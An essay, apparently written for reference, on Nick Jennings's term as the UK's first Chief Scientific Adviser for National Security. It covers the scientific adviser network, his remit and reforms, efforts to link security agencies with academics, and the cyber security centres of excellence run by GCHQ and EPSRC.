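# Nick Jennings as the UK's First Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, 2010–2015

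## How the post began and why a computer scientist held it

Nick Jennings, a British computer scientist, was the UK government's first Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, from 2010 to 2015. He researches multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs work together or compete. He remained a professor at the University of Southampton while he held the post, moved to Imperial College London in 2016 and became Vice-Chancellor of Loughborough University in 2021. At New Year 2016 he became a Companion of the Order of the Bath, an honour that recognised his work in both computing and national security.

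The government's current page for the post, *Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security*, lists two duties: giving independent scientific advice on national security, and working with the other chief scientific advisers on questions that cross departments. Danielle George took up the post in April 2025 for three years, according to techUK's *GCHQ appoints new Chief Scientific Advisor for National Security* (2025). Because the page's wording dates from long after Jennings left, it is only a rough guide to the job he took on in 2010.

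### The network of scientific advisers

Most UK ministries have a Chief Scientific Adviser (CSA), a senior scientist, often an academic, who gives the department independent advice. Under the current *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials*, a CSA typically works at director or director general level, near the top of the civil service. The CSA's job is to challenge the department from within by making sure the scientific evidence it relies on is robust, relevant and of high quality. Departments should give the CSA a seat on the executive board where appropriate.

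The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) leads these departmental advisers and personally advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. John Beddington, a population biologist, was GCSA from 2008 to 2013. According to Policy Forum's short biography, *John Beddington*, he encouraged every major department to recruit a CSA. In October 2009, the government announced in a notice carried by WiredGov that every major science-using department now had one, although the attached list showed the communities department's appointment as still pending.

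The independence of scientific advisers was contentious at the time. In late 2009 the Home Secretary dismissed David Nutt, who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, and scientists across the country argued about how ministers should treat outside advisers. Nutt was not a CSA, but the dispute affected anyone who advised the government from a university. According to the *Annual Review 2010-11* of the Government Office for Science (the GCSA's own staff), Beddington and the science minister then drew up a set of principles with the scientific community. The government published them in March 2010, and the new government that took power in May referred to them in its Ministerial Code.

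Through the network, a CSA with one specialism could draw on colleagues with others. When ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull disrupted UK airspace in April 2010, Beddington chaired an emergency group of CSAs from several departments, independent experts and a representative of the Civil Aviation Authority. The group met four times between 21 April and 24 June. Outside emergencies, CSAs were meeting informally every week and more formally every quarter by 2012-13, according to the Government Office for Science's *Annual Review 2012-2013*.

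Some departments gave their chief scientific advisers (CSAs) few resources. In autumn 2010, outside reviewers told even the business department, which was responsible for the country's research base, to put more resources into its CSA.

The GCSA also helps to recruit CSAs, set their objectives and manage their performance, according to the Institute for Government. The recruitment rules tightened during Jennings's time. In February 2012 a House of Lords committee recommended that departments should generally recruit CSAs from outside the civil service, as The Register (2012) reported. Beddington thought it unwise to rule out civil servants altogether. He told Civil Service World that the two sides had reached a compromise in which departments would advertise every CSA post externally, at director level or above. Jennings, a university professor, already came from outside the civil service,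 as the Lords preferred.

### The national security bodies and the risks of 2010

Britain has no single ministry of national security. *"Men of the Professor Type" Revisited* (Riley-Smith, 2012), a report for the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists the bodies whose research needs mattered in this field. The list dates from two years after Jennings's appointment, but it is a good guide to the community he advised.

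Three of the bodies are the security and intelligence agencies: MI5, which deals with threats inside the country; MI6 (the Secret Intelligence Service, or SIS), which gathers intelligence abroad; and GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security. UK Parliament's *MPs debate Intelligence and Security Committee report* (2011) describes the committee that examines the agencies' policy, administration and spending under an Act of 1994. Riley-Smith placed the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) next to the agencies. It advised on protective security, which means guarding sites, systems and people against attack. The Home Office contributed its counter-terrorism office and its Centre for Applied Science and Technology, the Cabinet Office its cyber security office, and the Ministry of Defence its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Riley-Smith also named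 several bodies with a wider interest, including the police and other law enforcement agencies, the Joint Intelligence Committee and the National Security Council.

Some of these bodies belonged to departments that had their own CSAs. The list of advisers in the Government Office for Science's *Annual Review 2011-12* includes the statistician Bernard Silverman at the Home Office and the chemist Vernon Gibson at the Ministry of Defence, but nobody for the Cabinet Office, the agencies or CPNI. On paper, then, the gap in scientific advice was mostly in the secret and semi-secret parts of the community.

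The government published a National Security Strategy in October 2010. By Riley-Smith's summary, it ranked four risks highest for the years to 2015:

- terrorism, including an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- hostile attacks on UK cyberspace, and large-scale cyber crime;
- major accidents or natural hazards, such as coastal flooding or a flu epidemic;
- international military crises.

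The Government Office for Science contributed to that strategy and to the defence review published with it. Afterwards the Office and the Cabinet Office set up a committee of officials, chaired by Beddington, to advise the National Security Council on science and technology. The Office's accounts of the committee do not name Jennings, so it is unknown what part, if any, he had in it.

In February 2012, a government White Paper on security technology gave a further list, reproduced by Riley-Smith, of seven research challenges suited to work with universities. Three are largely computing problems: protecting the country from cyber threats, extracting value from large and mixed sources of data, and building an accurate picture in real time from sensors in hostile places. The other four concern explosives, weapons of mass destruction, human and social behaviour, and the forecasting of future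 threats. Outside expertise had become more important because, by Riley-Smith's figures, the government's defence and security laboratories had shrunk from more than 60,000 scientists and researchers to fewer than 5,000 in about forty years.

### Jennings's career before 2010

Jennings told his story to Elisabetta Mori in March 2020 for *Prof. Nick Jennings CB* (2020), an Archives of IT oral history. He studied computer science at Exeter and spent his summers working for the Ministry of Defence on the Isle of Portland, where he had grown up. There he saw some early practical uses of AI. In 1988 he went to Queen Mary in London as a research assistant on ARCHON, a European project with about fifteen partners and one of the first large projects on multi-agent systems. His 1992 doctoral thesis dealt with how several clever programs could cooperate on a shared problem. Most AI researchers then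 were trying to build a single clever program, and Jennings wondered why anyone who could do that would stop at one. He tested his ideas on two cases from ARCHON's partners, one in electricity management and one from the particle physics laboratory CERN.

A multi-agent system consists of several autonomous programs, called agents, that cooperate, negotiate or compete, sometimes with people among them. In a system for scheduling an airline's repairs, each aircraft has an agent that tries to keep it flying until shortly before a part is likely to fail. Each repair shop also has an agent, and has room for only so many aircraft at once. If four aircraft are due in the same week at a shop with two bays, the agents must work out which two go in and whether the others can fly a little longer or go somewhere else. This is difficult because the best date for one aircraft may be a bad one for the fleet.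 Jennings has spent nearly twenty years with Aerogility, a company that sells simulations of this sort to airlines and defence manufacturers.

Jennings became a full professor at Queen Mary at 31 and moved to Southampton around 2000. There he joined a team putting sensors inside a Norwegian glacier. Nobody could recharge the sensors once they were in the ice, and he supplied algorithms to coordinate them so that they covered as much of the glacier as possible for as long as their batteries lasted. The first big project he led was ALADDIN (Autonomous Learning Agents for Decentralised Data and Information Systems). The defence company BAE Systems and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of university research, funded it with several million pounds. Southampton worked mainly on agents, Imperial College on machine learning and Oxford on decision-making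 under uncertainty. The researchers used disaster response as their test case, partly for its own sake and partly because it resembled the settings in which BAE Systems expected to use the technology.

By 2010, Jennings had led a large project with a defence company, and his methods dealt with scattered and incomplete information. This background fits the cyber risk in the National Security Strategy and, even better, the White Paper's challenge about sensors in hostile places, although the White Paper came out after his appointment and cannot have influenced it. His experience matched only part of the job. He told Mori that he knew cyber security and data analysis well but had to learn about home-made explosives and the behavioural science of terrorism.

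None of this explains why a computer scientist was chosen. In the interview, Jennings said that Beddington appointed him but not why Beddington wanted a computer scientist. Advisers in the network normally had expertise in only part of their department's work. On the 2011-12 list, a chemist advised the Foreign Office and an epidemiologist advised the Department for International Development. But computing was rare, and only Muffy Calder, at the Scottish Government, had it as her field.

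### The appointment, the title and the dates

Jennings told Mori that most departments had a CSA but national security did not, and that he had the privilege of being the first. Czyzewski (2016), in *Getting to know Professor Nick Jennings, Imperial's Vice-Provost for Research*, also quotes him calling himself the "inaugural post-holder". The government's biography, *Professor Nick Jennings*, gives his title and dates but does not mention that he was the first, so the claim rests mainly on his own word. He is unlikely to be wrong about whether he had a predecessor, but a 2010 document announcing the post would be better evidence.

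The length of the term is less clear. The government's biography gives 2010 to 2015, and Mori, in one of her questions, spoke of five years, but Czyzewski wrote of six. Jennings himself recalled about three years under Beddington and three under Mark Walport, who succeeded Beddington as GCSA on 1 April 2013. These accounts may be roughly consistent. CogX's *Anthony Finkelstein*, a speaker biography, dates the appointment of Jennings's successor to December 2015, and the UK Parliament (2025) record also gives 2015 as the year Finkelstein started. If Jennings began in spring 2010 and stayed until Finkelstein arrived, he served nearly three years under Beddington and two years and eight months under Walport, or about six years in total. If he began late in 2010, the total was about five. The sources do not give the month he began, so the term cannot be dated more exactly than 2010 to 2015.

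The title is harder to settle. In June 2012, midway through Jennings's term, Riley-Smith thanked him for his help and called him Chief Scientific Advisor at CPNI. The three sources that call him Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security (the government's biography, Czyzewski's profile and the interview with Mori) all date from after he left.

The Government Office for Science's annual reviews do not resolve this. The list of chief scientific advisers (CSAs) for 2011-12 covers twenty bodies, including the Forestry Commission and the Food Standards Agency. The 2012-13 list covers twenty-two, with Northern Ireland and the Met Office added. Neither list includes Jennings or has an entry for national security, the intelligence agencies or CPNI. Yet Beddington wrote in the foreword to the 2012-13 review that CSAs now covered every government department. The Office printed no list of CSAs in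 its *Annual Report 2013-14* or its *Annual Report 2014-15*.

Contrary to what those lists suggest, Jennings told Mori that he and the other chief scientific advisers met regularly as a network and worked on problems of interest to the whole of government. The government's biography supports his account of his title, but his word is the only evidence that he belonged to the network. The Office did not explain why it left him off its lists, and Riley-Smith did not explain the CPNI title. Searching under both titles would help anyone looking for traces of Jennings's work in documents from those years.

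## What the adviser oversaw and what Jennings says changed

Jennings described his remit in interviews with Czyzewski in 2016, soon after he left the post, and with Mori for Archives of IT in 2020. Both times he named the same four fields: cyber security, the analysis of very large data sets, explosives, and the science of human behaviour. He told Mori that his role was to oversee the science in all of them. He liked leading science across many disciplines, and he moved to Imperial because the job there let him keep doing that.

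### The four fields

Jennings said little about what the agencies wanted to know about cyber security, but a project from the middle of his term gives some idea. *Improving the relationship between National Security challenges and academic research* (Riley-Smith, 2013) describes a trial in which three officials met more than 40 academics from 13 institutions. The officials wanted to discuss threats, weak points in systems and ways to reduce them, as well as the economics, management and communication of security, so their interest was not purely technical.

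Jennings told Mori that data analysis helped people "to understand what's going on in a particular situation". Such analysis could involve recorded speech. In one trial, Riley-Smith explored whether university researchers could work on an unnamed authority's collection of recordings, some of them from telephone intercepts. By law, the authority could disclose such material only as far as its own functions required. Riley-Smith established that those functions could include research to make the authority more effective, and an official there provisionally approved releasing the unclassified part.

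The agencies needed to know what home-made explosives people could make, whether they would work and how to reduce the danger. Early in 2013 a charitable trust commissioned a second round of meetings with academics, this time on detecting and countering such devices. CPNI was one of three bodies due to nominate officials for the meetings. Riley-Smith again describes Jennings in the report as CPNI's Chief Scientific Advisor, so of the documented activities, this one matches his remit most closely. Riley-Smith does not say that Jennings proposed the meetings.

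The behavioural scientists worked on why people turn to terrorism and which interventions might stop them, subjects far from Jennings's own research. When Mori asked what he would change about his career, Jennings said he wished he had spent more of it on understanding people and less on software and automation, though he did not connect this with his government work.

The job also took him to Afghanistan, Pakistan, Uganda and Kenya, according to Czyzewski, who did not explain what he did there.

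### Separate laboratories and short horizons

Jennings told Mori that some of the science was great and that the national security bodies employed a decent number of scientists. But they worked in different laboratories and rarely talked to one another, and no senior person led or coordinated them. He had told Czyzewski much the same in 2016, adding that science had lacked "senior advocacy at board level".

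The other problem was that many people in national security were very good at fixing something that had to work today or next week, but for them "long-term might be next month". Jennings accepted that this short-term focus suited operations, such as disrupting a terrorist group or spying on a foreign government, but it does not suit research that takes years to produce anything usable.

To fix this, he set up what he called a science function to prepare for longer-term needs. He first had to find resources and influence and work out how the role should operate. He did not tell either interviewer how many people the function employed, what it spent or what it worked on. He told Czyzewski that many of the improvements were "relatively simple and obvious" and made a huge difference, but he gave no examples. His claim is plausible, because introducing scientists who barely know of each other's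 work takes little effort and may help a lot.

He also had to learn how to persuade people. A paper in a good journal carried weight in a university, but officials were "highly indifferent" to it. They wanted to know what they could use the science for, and they weighed it against other considerations. Jennings said the community was receptive, but he needed time to work out how to be effective and which issues to pursue. He found this hard even though he had spent much of his career on practical applications with companies. He explained that he had always done that work from inside a university.

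### Checking the account

All of this comes from two interviews Jennings gave after he had left the post. One was a welcome profile by his new employer and the other a history of his whole career, and neither interviewer pressed him for figures or specific decisions. Secrecy may have prevented him from giving any. Without them, outsiders cannot measure the "gratifying improvement" he told Czyzewski he had seen.

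Riley-Smith's work supports parts of the diagnosis. His main finding was that officials and academics struggled to work together, whereas Jennings was talking about gaps inside government. Two of Riley-Smith's details are more relevant to those gaps. He found departments "moving along parallel tracks and at different speeds" on intellectual property. In August 2012, he and the research councils also set up a way for officials to ask about current research. They told teams in six departments and agencies about it, but none used it. Feedback that November suggested that some teams already had informal contacts and others did not think it a priority. This fits what Jennings said about short horizons, but the two accounts may not be fully independent, since Riley-Smith thanked Jennings for his help. Riley-Smith's details also show that some of the problems remained more than two years into Jennings's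 term.

Attitudes were changing in places. In September 2012 the Centre for Defence Enterprise, acting for MI5 and GCHQ, invited outsiders to propose research in a call titled Finding the Threat. The Centre received a record number of responses from universities and smaller companies, though only about 15% of applicants were academics, and funded more than 30 proposals. Riley-Smith did not connect Jennings with this scheme either.

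Jennings was not the only senior scientist in the field, so if coordination did improve, others may deserve some of the credit. Lord Hunt of Chesterton, a former head of the Met Office, mentioned GCHQ's chief mathematician in a Lords debate in October 2012. Beddington chaired the officials' science committee, and his office commissioned a short review of cyber security skills and gaps in industry and universities, which went to the National Security Council, according to the Government Office for Science. In 2013 Riley-Smith listed eight practical recommendations, assigning six wholly or partly to Beddington's committee and none to Jennings.

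### The assessments that left the post out

Several bodies assessed departmental advisers during these years, and an independent assessment of Jennings's post would have been useful. The fullest inquiry was the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *The role and functions of departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2012). Lord Krebs, introducing the debate on it in Hansard's *Chief Scientific Advisers* (2012), said an effective adviser needed authority, independence and access to ministers. The committee had heard of advisers who rarely or never saw their Secretary of State. The government fully accepted eight of the committee's 19 recommendations. It refused to promise that every adviser would come from outside the civil service, routinely sit on the departmental board and rank as a director general or higher. Krebs counted 14 departmental advisers and did not mention national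 security.

The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a lobby group, gave evidence to the same inquiry. CaSE (2011) reported that only three departments gave their adviser a place on the management board, five gave the adviser direct control of the research budget and four had a science advisory council. Its scorecard rated 15 departments up to October 2012. The Home Office scored four out of six and the Ministry of Defence three, but Jennings's post has no entry. The Government Office for Science also reviewed how departments used science. The reviews it named for 2010 to 2012 covered defence, transport, education and several other departments, but not the agencies or CPNI.

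Jennings's appointment met some of CaSE's six tests, but the evidence on the others is incomplete. He came from outside the civil service and had relevant expertise for part of the remit. He implied that science gained a voice at board level but did not say that he had a seat. It is unknown whether he met ministers regularly, controlled a budget or had an advisory council.

One official document, a government written answer from the second half of 2015, does list Jennings among the chief scientific advisers then in post. The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Chief Scientific Advisers*, places him under "National Security" with an appointment date of June 2010. It shows that the government counted him as one of its CSAs and used the title before he left, but it does not assess his work. The June 2010 date gives him about five and a half years in the post, which explains why some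 accounts give five years and others six.

Public disagreement would also be evidence that an adviser had challenged officials, but advisers had reasons to avoid it. In the same Lords debate, Lord Jenkin of Roding said that David MacKay, the adviser at the energy department, had given an earlier inquiry his own views on nuclear research, which differed from those of a departmental official. According to Jenkin, the official complained of having been made to look foolish, and the department's most senior civil servant reprimanded MacKay. MacKay later told the committee that he now held back in public and argued his case strongly inside the department. An adviser to secret agencies was even less free to speak publicly, so the lack of any known dispute is weak evidence of how much Jennings challenged officials.

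Jennings's 2016 honour, partly for "national security science", shows that the government valued his service. The citation includes no specific achievement, so it is not confirmation that his reforms worked.

### The office under his successors

Anthony Finkelstein, a software engineering professor at University College London, succeeded Jennings and stayed until 2021. His office told Parliament in May 2021, in the Cabinet Office's *Building the S&T Edge*, that the adviser sat on the boards of the relevant organisations and met their heads regularly. It said a council of outside scientists and engineers helped to evaluate programmes.

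The office had also adopted Science Plans, each covering one area of operations. Scientists and operational staff jointly owned each plan and reviewed it every year, and the operational staff had to commit resources to their part. This addressed the problem Jennings had encountered, because officials who help choose the research have already said how they want to use it.

The 2020 spending review had given the office's science and technology programme, known as STEP, four years of funding. Some of the money was for speculative, long-term work on technologies such as cheap space systems and privacy tools. The funding also covered behavioural science, data science and finding weaknesses in systems, three areas close to Jennings's old remit. Explosives do not appear in the public description, but it leaves out classified work.

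Some of the old problems persisted. The 2021 evidence called for an end to duplication across departments and for a stronger scientific voice in the National Security Secretariat, the officials who support the National Security Council. Finkelstein was still critical in November 2025, when he told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the government's capacity to gather and analyse scientific and technical intelligence was "inadequate" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He was speaking mainly about Britain's knowledge of global technological competition, which is a different weakness from the lack of communication between laboratories.

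Alex van Someren, who followed Finkelstein, came from business. The Alan Turing Institute's *Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, UK Government* lists two software and security companies that he co-founded and that went public. In the 1980s he worked on the BBC Micro, the first computer Jennings used.

A later job notice, reposted by the listings site Jobijoba, describes the post more precisely than anything from Jennings's time. The adviser reports to the Director of GCHQ, sits on the boards of all three agencies and is the official responsible for STEP, but has no wider executive powers. The grade is director general, which the Lords wanted in 2012 for every CSA. Jennings's grade is unknown.

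The table compares these later arrangements with the evidence from Jennings's term.

| Later arrangement | Evidence from 2010 to 2015 |
|---|---|
| Membership of the CSA network | The 2015 written answer lists Jennings |
| Seats on the agencies' boards | Jennings implied that science gained a voice at board level, but did not mention a seat |
| Long-term research | Jennings said he set up a science function for this |
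| Science Plans | None, and the 2021 evidence does not say when they began |
| Science advisory council | None, and its starting date is also missing |
| STEP's four-year funding | None; the money came about five years after he left |
| Reporting to the Director of GCHQ | None; Riley-Smith placed Jennings at CPNI in 2012 and 2013 |

Only the first row is supported by a document from the period. The evidence linking Jennings to the board-level voice and the long-term research is his own account. He may also have begun the Science Plans or the council, but no public source shows that he did. The STEP funding dates from Finkelstein's time.

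Danielle George, a radio frequency engineer, is the first holder of the post from outside computing. In 2026 she gave the Prince Philip Lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. RUSI says Lord Evans, a former head of MI5, hosted it. SoS-VO's *GCHQ Chief Scientific Adviser Highlights the Critical Role of Science* summarises GCHQ's own account of the lecture. George drew on her move from a university into the intelligence community, as Jennings had with Mori. She spoke of what researchers bring to security decisions, such as skill in handling uncertainty and weighing evidence, while Jennings had stressed how little his academic record counted with officials.

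## Building cyber security research in universities

While Jennings was trying to bring scientists inside the national security bodies closer together, those bodies were also struggling to work with university scientists. For his Cambridge study of the problem, Riley-Smith interviewed 76 people between January and June 2012: 39 academics, 11 people from industry and 26 officials, 12 of them from the agencies. He chose to interview more outsiders than officials, and most of the researchers had already worked with government. The interviews are a good guide to what frustrated experienced people on both sides, but not a representative survey.

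### What officials and academics complained about

Problems with trust and communication came up most often, raised by 39 interviewees, followed by a clash of cultures (32) and resources and red tape (28). These figures add up to 99, so some interviewees must have raised more than one.

Academics described the agencies as a closed shop that took more than it gave. One said friendly officials visited laboratories, asked interesting questions and left without giving anything back. Researchers wanted real problems and data they could not get elsewhere, and without the data some projects failed or produced poor work. Officials were unwilling to release even anonymised data because they feared someone could work out what they had removed.

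Secrecy also clashed with how academics build careers. "We cannot have our research evaluated on invisible outputs," one told Riley-Smith, adding that secret work was consultancy and should cost far more. This objection was weakening by 2012, because the new national assessment of university research could take secret work into account. Few academics had security clearance. Some objected to defence work on ethical grounds, and others thought clearance was incompatible with open research.

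Officials and academics complained about each other's culture. Officials thought academics drifted from the agreed plan towards whatever interested them and seldom turned research into something usable. Academics thought officials set narrow, short-term requirements, expected every project to succeed and changed jobs every few years. Jennings, working inside government, made a similar complaint about short-term thinking.

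Government budgets ran from year to year while research projects lasted longer, and officials tended to assume that academics would advise them for free. When 25 people from government, universities and industry discussed the findings at the Royal Society in June 2012, most thought the problems with money and paperwork could be solved. Riley-Smith concluded that the barriers were mainly cultural. In his final report, in February 2013, he called them both cultural and structural, which seems fairer because a change in attitudes would not make annual budgets fit longer projects.

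He also found collaborations that worked. GCHQ ran summer workshops on applied mathematics, and in November 2011 seventeen research teams presented work on screening people, baggage and cargo. But many British researchers took part in security research funded by the United States or the European Union, partly because their own government offered them so little.

### Small experiments in working together

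In the second half of 2012 Riley-Smith tried several remedies. The most successful was the fellowship in which three officials discussed cyber security with academics. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's *National Security Fellows*, one official was a researcher at CPNI and another an internet specialist at HMGCC, a government communications engineering centre. The third was a technical lead at CESG, GCHQ's information security arm. They spent two days in Cambridge, one in London and two in Oxford, and met 43 researchers, 25 of them computer scientists.

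The three officials gave the 24 meetings and panels an average score of 3.57 out of 5 for usefulness. Only one event got full marks from all three. They gave a higher score, 4.33, when asked whether they were now more likely to seek academic advice. One official had not expected to learn so much from philosophers. These scores are encouraging, but they come from three people who had just finished the programme. The choice of academics was also narrow, as 25 of the 43 came from Oxford or Cambridge.

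The test of releasing speech recordings made less progress. One agency and a group of speech researchers worked through the legal, technical and security questions, and Riley-Smith thought careful selection and editing could reduce the risks of releasing more than the unclassified part. By February 2013 he had shown that a release was possible in principle, but he did not report that any researcher had yet used the recordings. The service for finding current research was a clearer failure, since it went unused.

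About forty officials and researchers met at Chicheley Hall in December 2012 to discuss the results. David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, closed the meeting by criticising both sides. He told officials to stop expecting academic advice for free and returning to the same few favourites. He also said they should explain the operational problem they faced instead of arriving with a specification and asking for a solution. Academics, he said, had to accept that some information would stay secret, but he thought they could still do plenty of interesting research without it.

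Omand also suggested a written agreement between the security bodies and the scientific community, modelled on the principles for scientific advice that followed David Nutt's dismissal. Riley-Smith adopted the idea as a recommendation. Such an agreement could have protected academic freedom, which researchers in this field had particular reason to worry about, but someone would still have had to decide what counted as a legitimate secret.

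### How the centres of excellence worked

GCHQ and EPSRC had started on a larger scheme before Riley-Smith began his interviews. It gave selected universities the title of Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research (ACE-CSR). The scheme was part of the National Cyber Security Programme, a five-year, £860 million partnership between government and industry, according to the UK government's *Developing our capability in cyber security* (2015).

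EPSRC and GCHQ (2012) set out the scheme's history and aims in their second call for applications. They had worked out a joint strategy with the business department and the Cabinet Office's cyber security office. In October 2011 they invited universities to apply, and by March 2012 they had identified the first centres. They wanted to find out where British research was strong and where it needed help. They also hoped to help officials and companies find the right academics, and to help academics learn what problems government and business had. The last two aims closely match the complaints Riley-Smith heard, but the first call came before his study, so the study cannot have inspired the scheme.

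The first eight universities were Bristol, Imperial College London, Lancaster, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, Royal Holloway, Southampton and University College London. *Academic excellence rewarded* (Martin, 2012) reported that each also received £50,000. The centres opened on 1 July 2012 for five years, according to Imperial College London.

An award of £50,000 is small in a field where a single research grant can run into millions. By 2015, members of Imperial's centre had held more than £25 million in grants over five years, from research councils, the European Union, industry and defence. The award mostly recognised work that other funders were already paying for. Bristol applied for an EPSRC grant alongside its bid for recognition. UKRI's *Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research*, the public record of that grant, gives the long-term goal as coordinating existing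 research under one university-wide centre.

Recognition could lead to more money later. When three universities gained the title in 2018, New Electronics' *Universities recognised as centres of excellence for cyber security research* reported that they would be able to bid for research funding. The title also made a university more visible to students, companies and officials, who could use the government's brochure to find out which centre worked on subjects such as malware or bank cards.

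Birmingham, Cambridge and Newcastle joined after the first round, and Kent and Surrey followed in March 2015, bringing the number of centres to thirteen. Kent and Surrey initially received the title for only two years, according to Professional Security. By 2020 there were nineteen centres, according to *Developing our capability in cyber security* (2020), published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC, a part of GCHQ created after the scheme began, now runs it with EPSRC.

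The latest known total is 21 centres, from the round announced in 2024. Four of them were new, according to the University of Kent (2024), whose own title now runs to January 2029. The other 17 had held the title before, so at least two of the 19 centres from 2020 were no longer on the list.

The current criteria come from NCSC's *Academic Centres of Excellence in Cyber Security Research* (2023), the call for that round. The head of the university must sign a letter of support, and the university must then provide evidence under five headings:

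- a strategy for the next five years and at least five permanent or long-term research staff in the field;
- a CV for each of these researchers, showing a proven record in cyber security;
- support for researchers' careers, with details of ten completed doctoral theses and ten still in progress;
- five years of outside research funding, and up to five projects that had a clear effect;
- partnerships with other universities, government and industry.

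At least three members of a panel drawn from government, industry and universities read each application separately. They then agree a grade of A, B or C for each of five headings, and the university needs an A in all of them. The number of winners is not limited, so universities are judged against a standard more than against each other. A rise in the number of centres could therefore come from better research, more applications or changes in the criteria.

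### Research institutes and doctoral training

The first academic research institute in cyber security came with substantial research money, unlike the ACE-CSR title. EPSRC held a workshop on 14 and 15 December 2011, and only people who attended could lead a proposal. The call, reproduced in the University of Lincoln's *Invitation for Proposals* (2012), was for academics who would work with GCHQ on the basic questions behind cyber security and publish their results openly.

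The institute opened in September 2012 as the Research Institute in the Science of Cyber Security. It had no building of its own. Researchers at seven universities, including social scientists, mathematicians and computer scientists, worked with each other and with security experts from industry. GCHQ and EPSRC's *UK's First Academic Institute to Investigate the "Science of Cyber Security"* gives its grant as £3.8 million. Its founders were GCHQ, the research councils' security programme (led by EPSRC) and the business department, according to the UK government's *UK's first Cyber Security Academic Research Institute* (2012).

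The founders wanted to help organisations make informed decisions about protecting themselves. A company may know many ways to improve its security but not which are worth paying for. Choosing between them takes economics and psychology as well as computing, because a measure that works in a laboratory may fail if it is too expensive or staff find ways round it. The officials in the fellowship trial similarly wanted to know how to put the benefits and risks of cyber security into figures for a company's board.

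Almost all companies welcomed the institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Academic research institute to investigate the "Science of Cyber Security"*. The supporters it quoted were from BAE Systems Detica and FireEye, which sold security services and so had an interest in public investment in the field. The magazine also reported that Cambridge, home of the prominent security researcher Ross Anderson, was in neither the institute nor the first eight centres. Cambridge later gained the ACE-CSR title.

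A second institute followed in 2013. Its researchers worked on software that automatically checks other software for weaknesses before anyone puts it into use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK academic research institute for software analysis and verification*. By July 2015, Imperial was leading this institute and another on industrial control systems. According to Alifandi's *Imperial sets out cyber security research priorities*, the network has since grown to four institutes. They cover software, hardware, the human and social side of security, and systems that connect computers to physical machinery.

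In July 2012 the government also announced plans for Centres for Doctoral Training to bring new people into cyber security research. Students would spend four years combining master's-level courses in several subjects with an original research project, and the first were due to start in autumn 2013. EPSRC was to oversee the centres, which could receive up to £8 million over seven years, partly from the National Cyber Security Programme.

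Some of Riley-Smith's interviewees feared that doctoral training centres in general would shut out good small research teams, much as government lists of approved suppliers did. Others hoped the centres would make academics less narrow. Both could be right, because teaching students several subjects at once usually requires a large group.

### Whether the schemes worked

The sponsors consider the centres of excellence a success. In its 2023 call, NCSC said the government believed the programme had brought "considerable added value". Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, wrote in the 2020 brochure that British cyber security research was often split between academic disciplines when the scheme began. He said hundreds of academics in fields from computer science to law now belonged to an active community that advised government and trained new researchers.

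Fleming's account is believable, but GCHQ was praising its own scheme, and neither he nor NCSC gave a figure for how much research or how many specialists the scheme had added. The universities' figures do not show this either. Imperial's members had supervised more than 53 doctoral students in the five years to 2015, and Newcastle had awarded 12 doctorates in cyber security, with 15 more in progress. But universities needed a strong record to win the title, so some of this work would have happened anyway.

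The same difficulty arises with individual successes. Researchers at Birmingham found weaknesses in the electronic locks and immobilisers of more than 150 car models, and manufacturers moved to more secure systems as a result. But Birmingham's centre also had money from EPSRC, NCSC, the European Union and companies, so it is hard to separate the title's effect from that of the funding. A convincing test would compare universities that just met the criteria with those that just missed them, and follow both for several years.

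The case is stronger for the first institute and the doctoral centres, because they paid for research and training directly. Without that money, some projects and doctorates would probably not have happened, though some researchers might have found funding elsewhere. The sums were modest. The first institute's grant, the maximum planned for doctoral training and the first eight centres' £50,000 awards total about £12 million, compared with £860 million for the whole programme.

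### Secrecy and the agencies' influence

GCHQ helped choose the centres and set up the institutes, which gave an intelligence agency some influence over an academic field. Researchers who depend on an agency's goodwill may avoid subjects it dislikes, or neglect other problems to work on the agency's. Riley-Smith's interviewees had already raised ethical objections to defence work and the conflict between secrecy and open publication. They had also complained that officials took more than they gave, and a scheme that made academics easier to find could have made it easier for officials to take from them.

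The sponsors did build in some protection. The first institute's researchers were to publish openly, and EPSRC, a civilian funder, shared the leadership of both schemes. The recognised centres also worked on subjects that can make surveillance harder. In 2015 Cambridge listed anonymity and censorship among its specialisms, and University College London listed technologies that protect privacy. This suggests that GCHQ did not want to recognise only research that was convenient for it.

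The current rules leave NCSC some influence. Every completed thesis in an application must contribute to a subject in CyBOK, a general guide to cyber security knowledge, or to NCSC's own list of research problems. A university can qualify without working on NCSC's problems. These rules would not show whether a researcher had quietly dropped an awkward project, which is the harm critics have most reason to fear and the hardest to detect.

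### Jennings's part in the schemes

The centres, the first institutes and the plans for doctoral training date from Jennings's years in office, and cyber security was one of his four fields. The recorded sponsors are GCHQ, EPSRC and several government departments and bodies. None of this shows that he designed or launched the schemes, or chose the universities.

Jennings's closest link to the centres of excellence is through CPNI. The government's 2015 brochure lists CPNI as a sponsor of the centres, and Riley-Smith's reports place Jennings there. A chief scientific adviser at CPNI would probably have known about the scheme and may well have advised on it. But EPSRC and GCHQ did not list CPNI among the four bodies that drew up the original strategy, so its sponsorship is weak evidence of who had the idea.

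Riley-Smith thanked Jennings in both of his reports but did not explain what Jennings had done. The thanks do not connect Jennings to the centres or the institutes, which Riley-Smith did not run.

Southampton, where Jennings was still a professor, was among the first eight centres. This would have been a good reason to keep him out of the selection, whatever he thought of the scheme. The best places to look for any part he played in the scheme would be the list of first assessors and the minutes of the group that wrote the strategy. Until those records become available, credit for the scheme should go to its recorded sponsors.

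## What Jennings has said about technology and security

Almost everything Jennings has said in public about technology and security dates from 2016 or later, after he had left the government.

### Remarks made in office

On 5 December 2014, Jennings gave a half-hour talk, *Protecting and promoting the UK in a digital world*, at an event on intelligent cities in London (Jennings, 2014). The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, keeps the recording behind a login. The talk's public summary is a single sentence that restates the title, so his argument is not publicly known.

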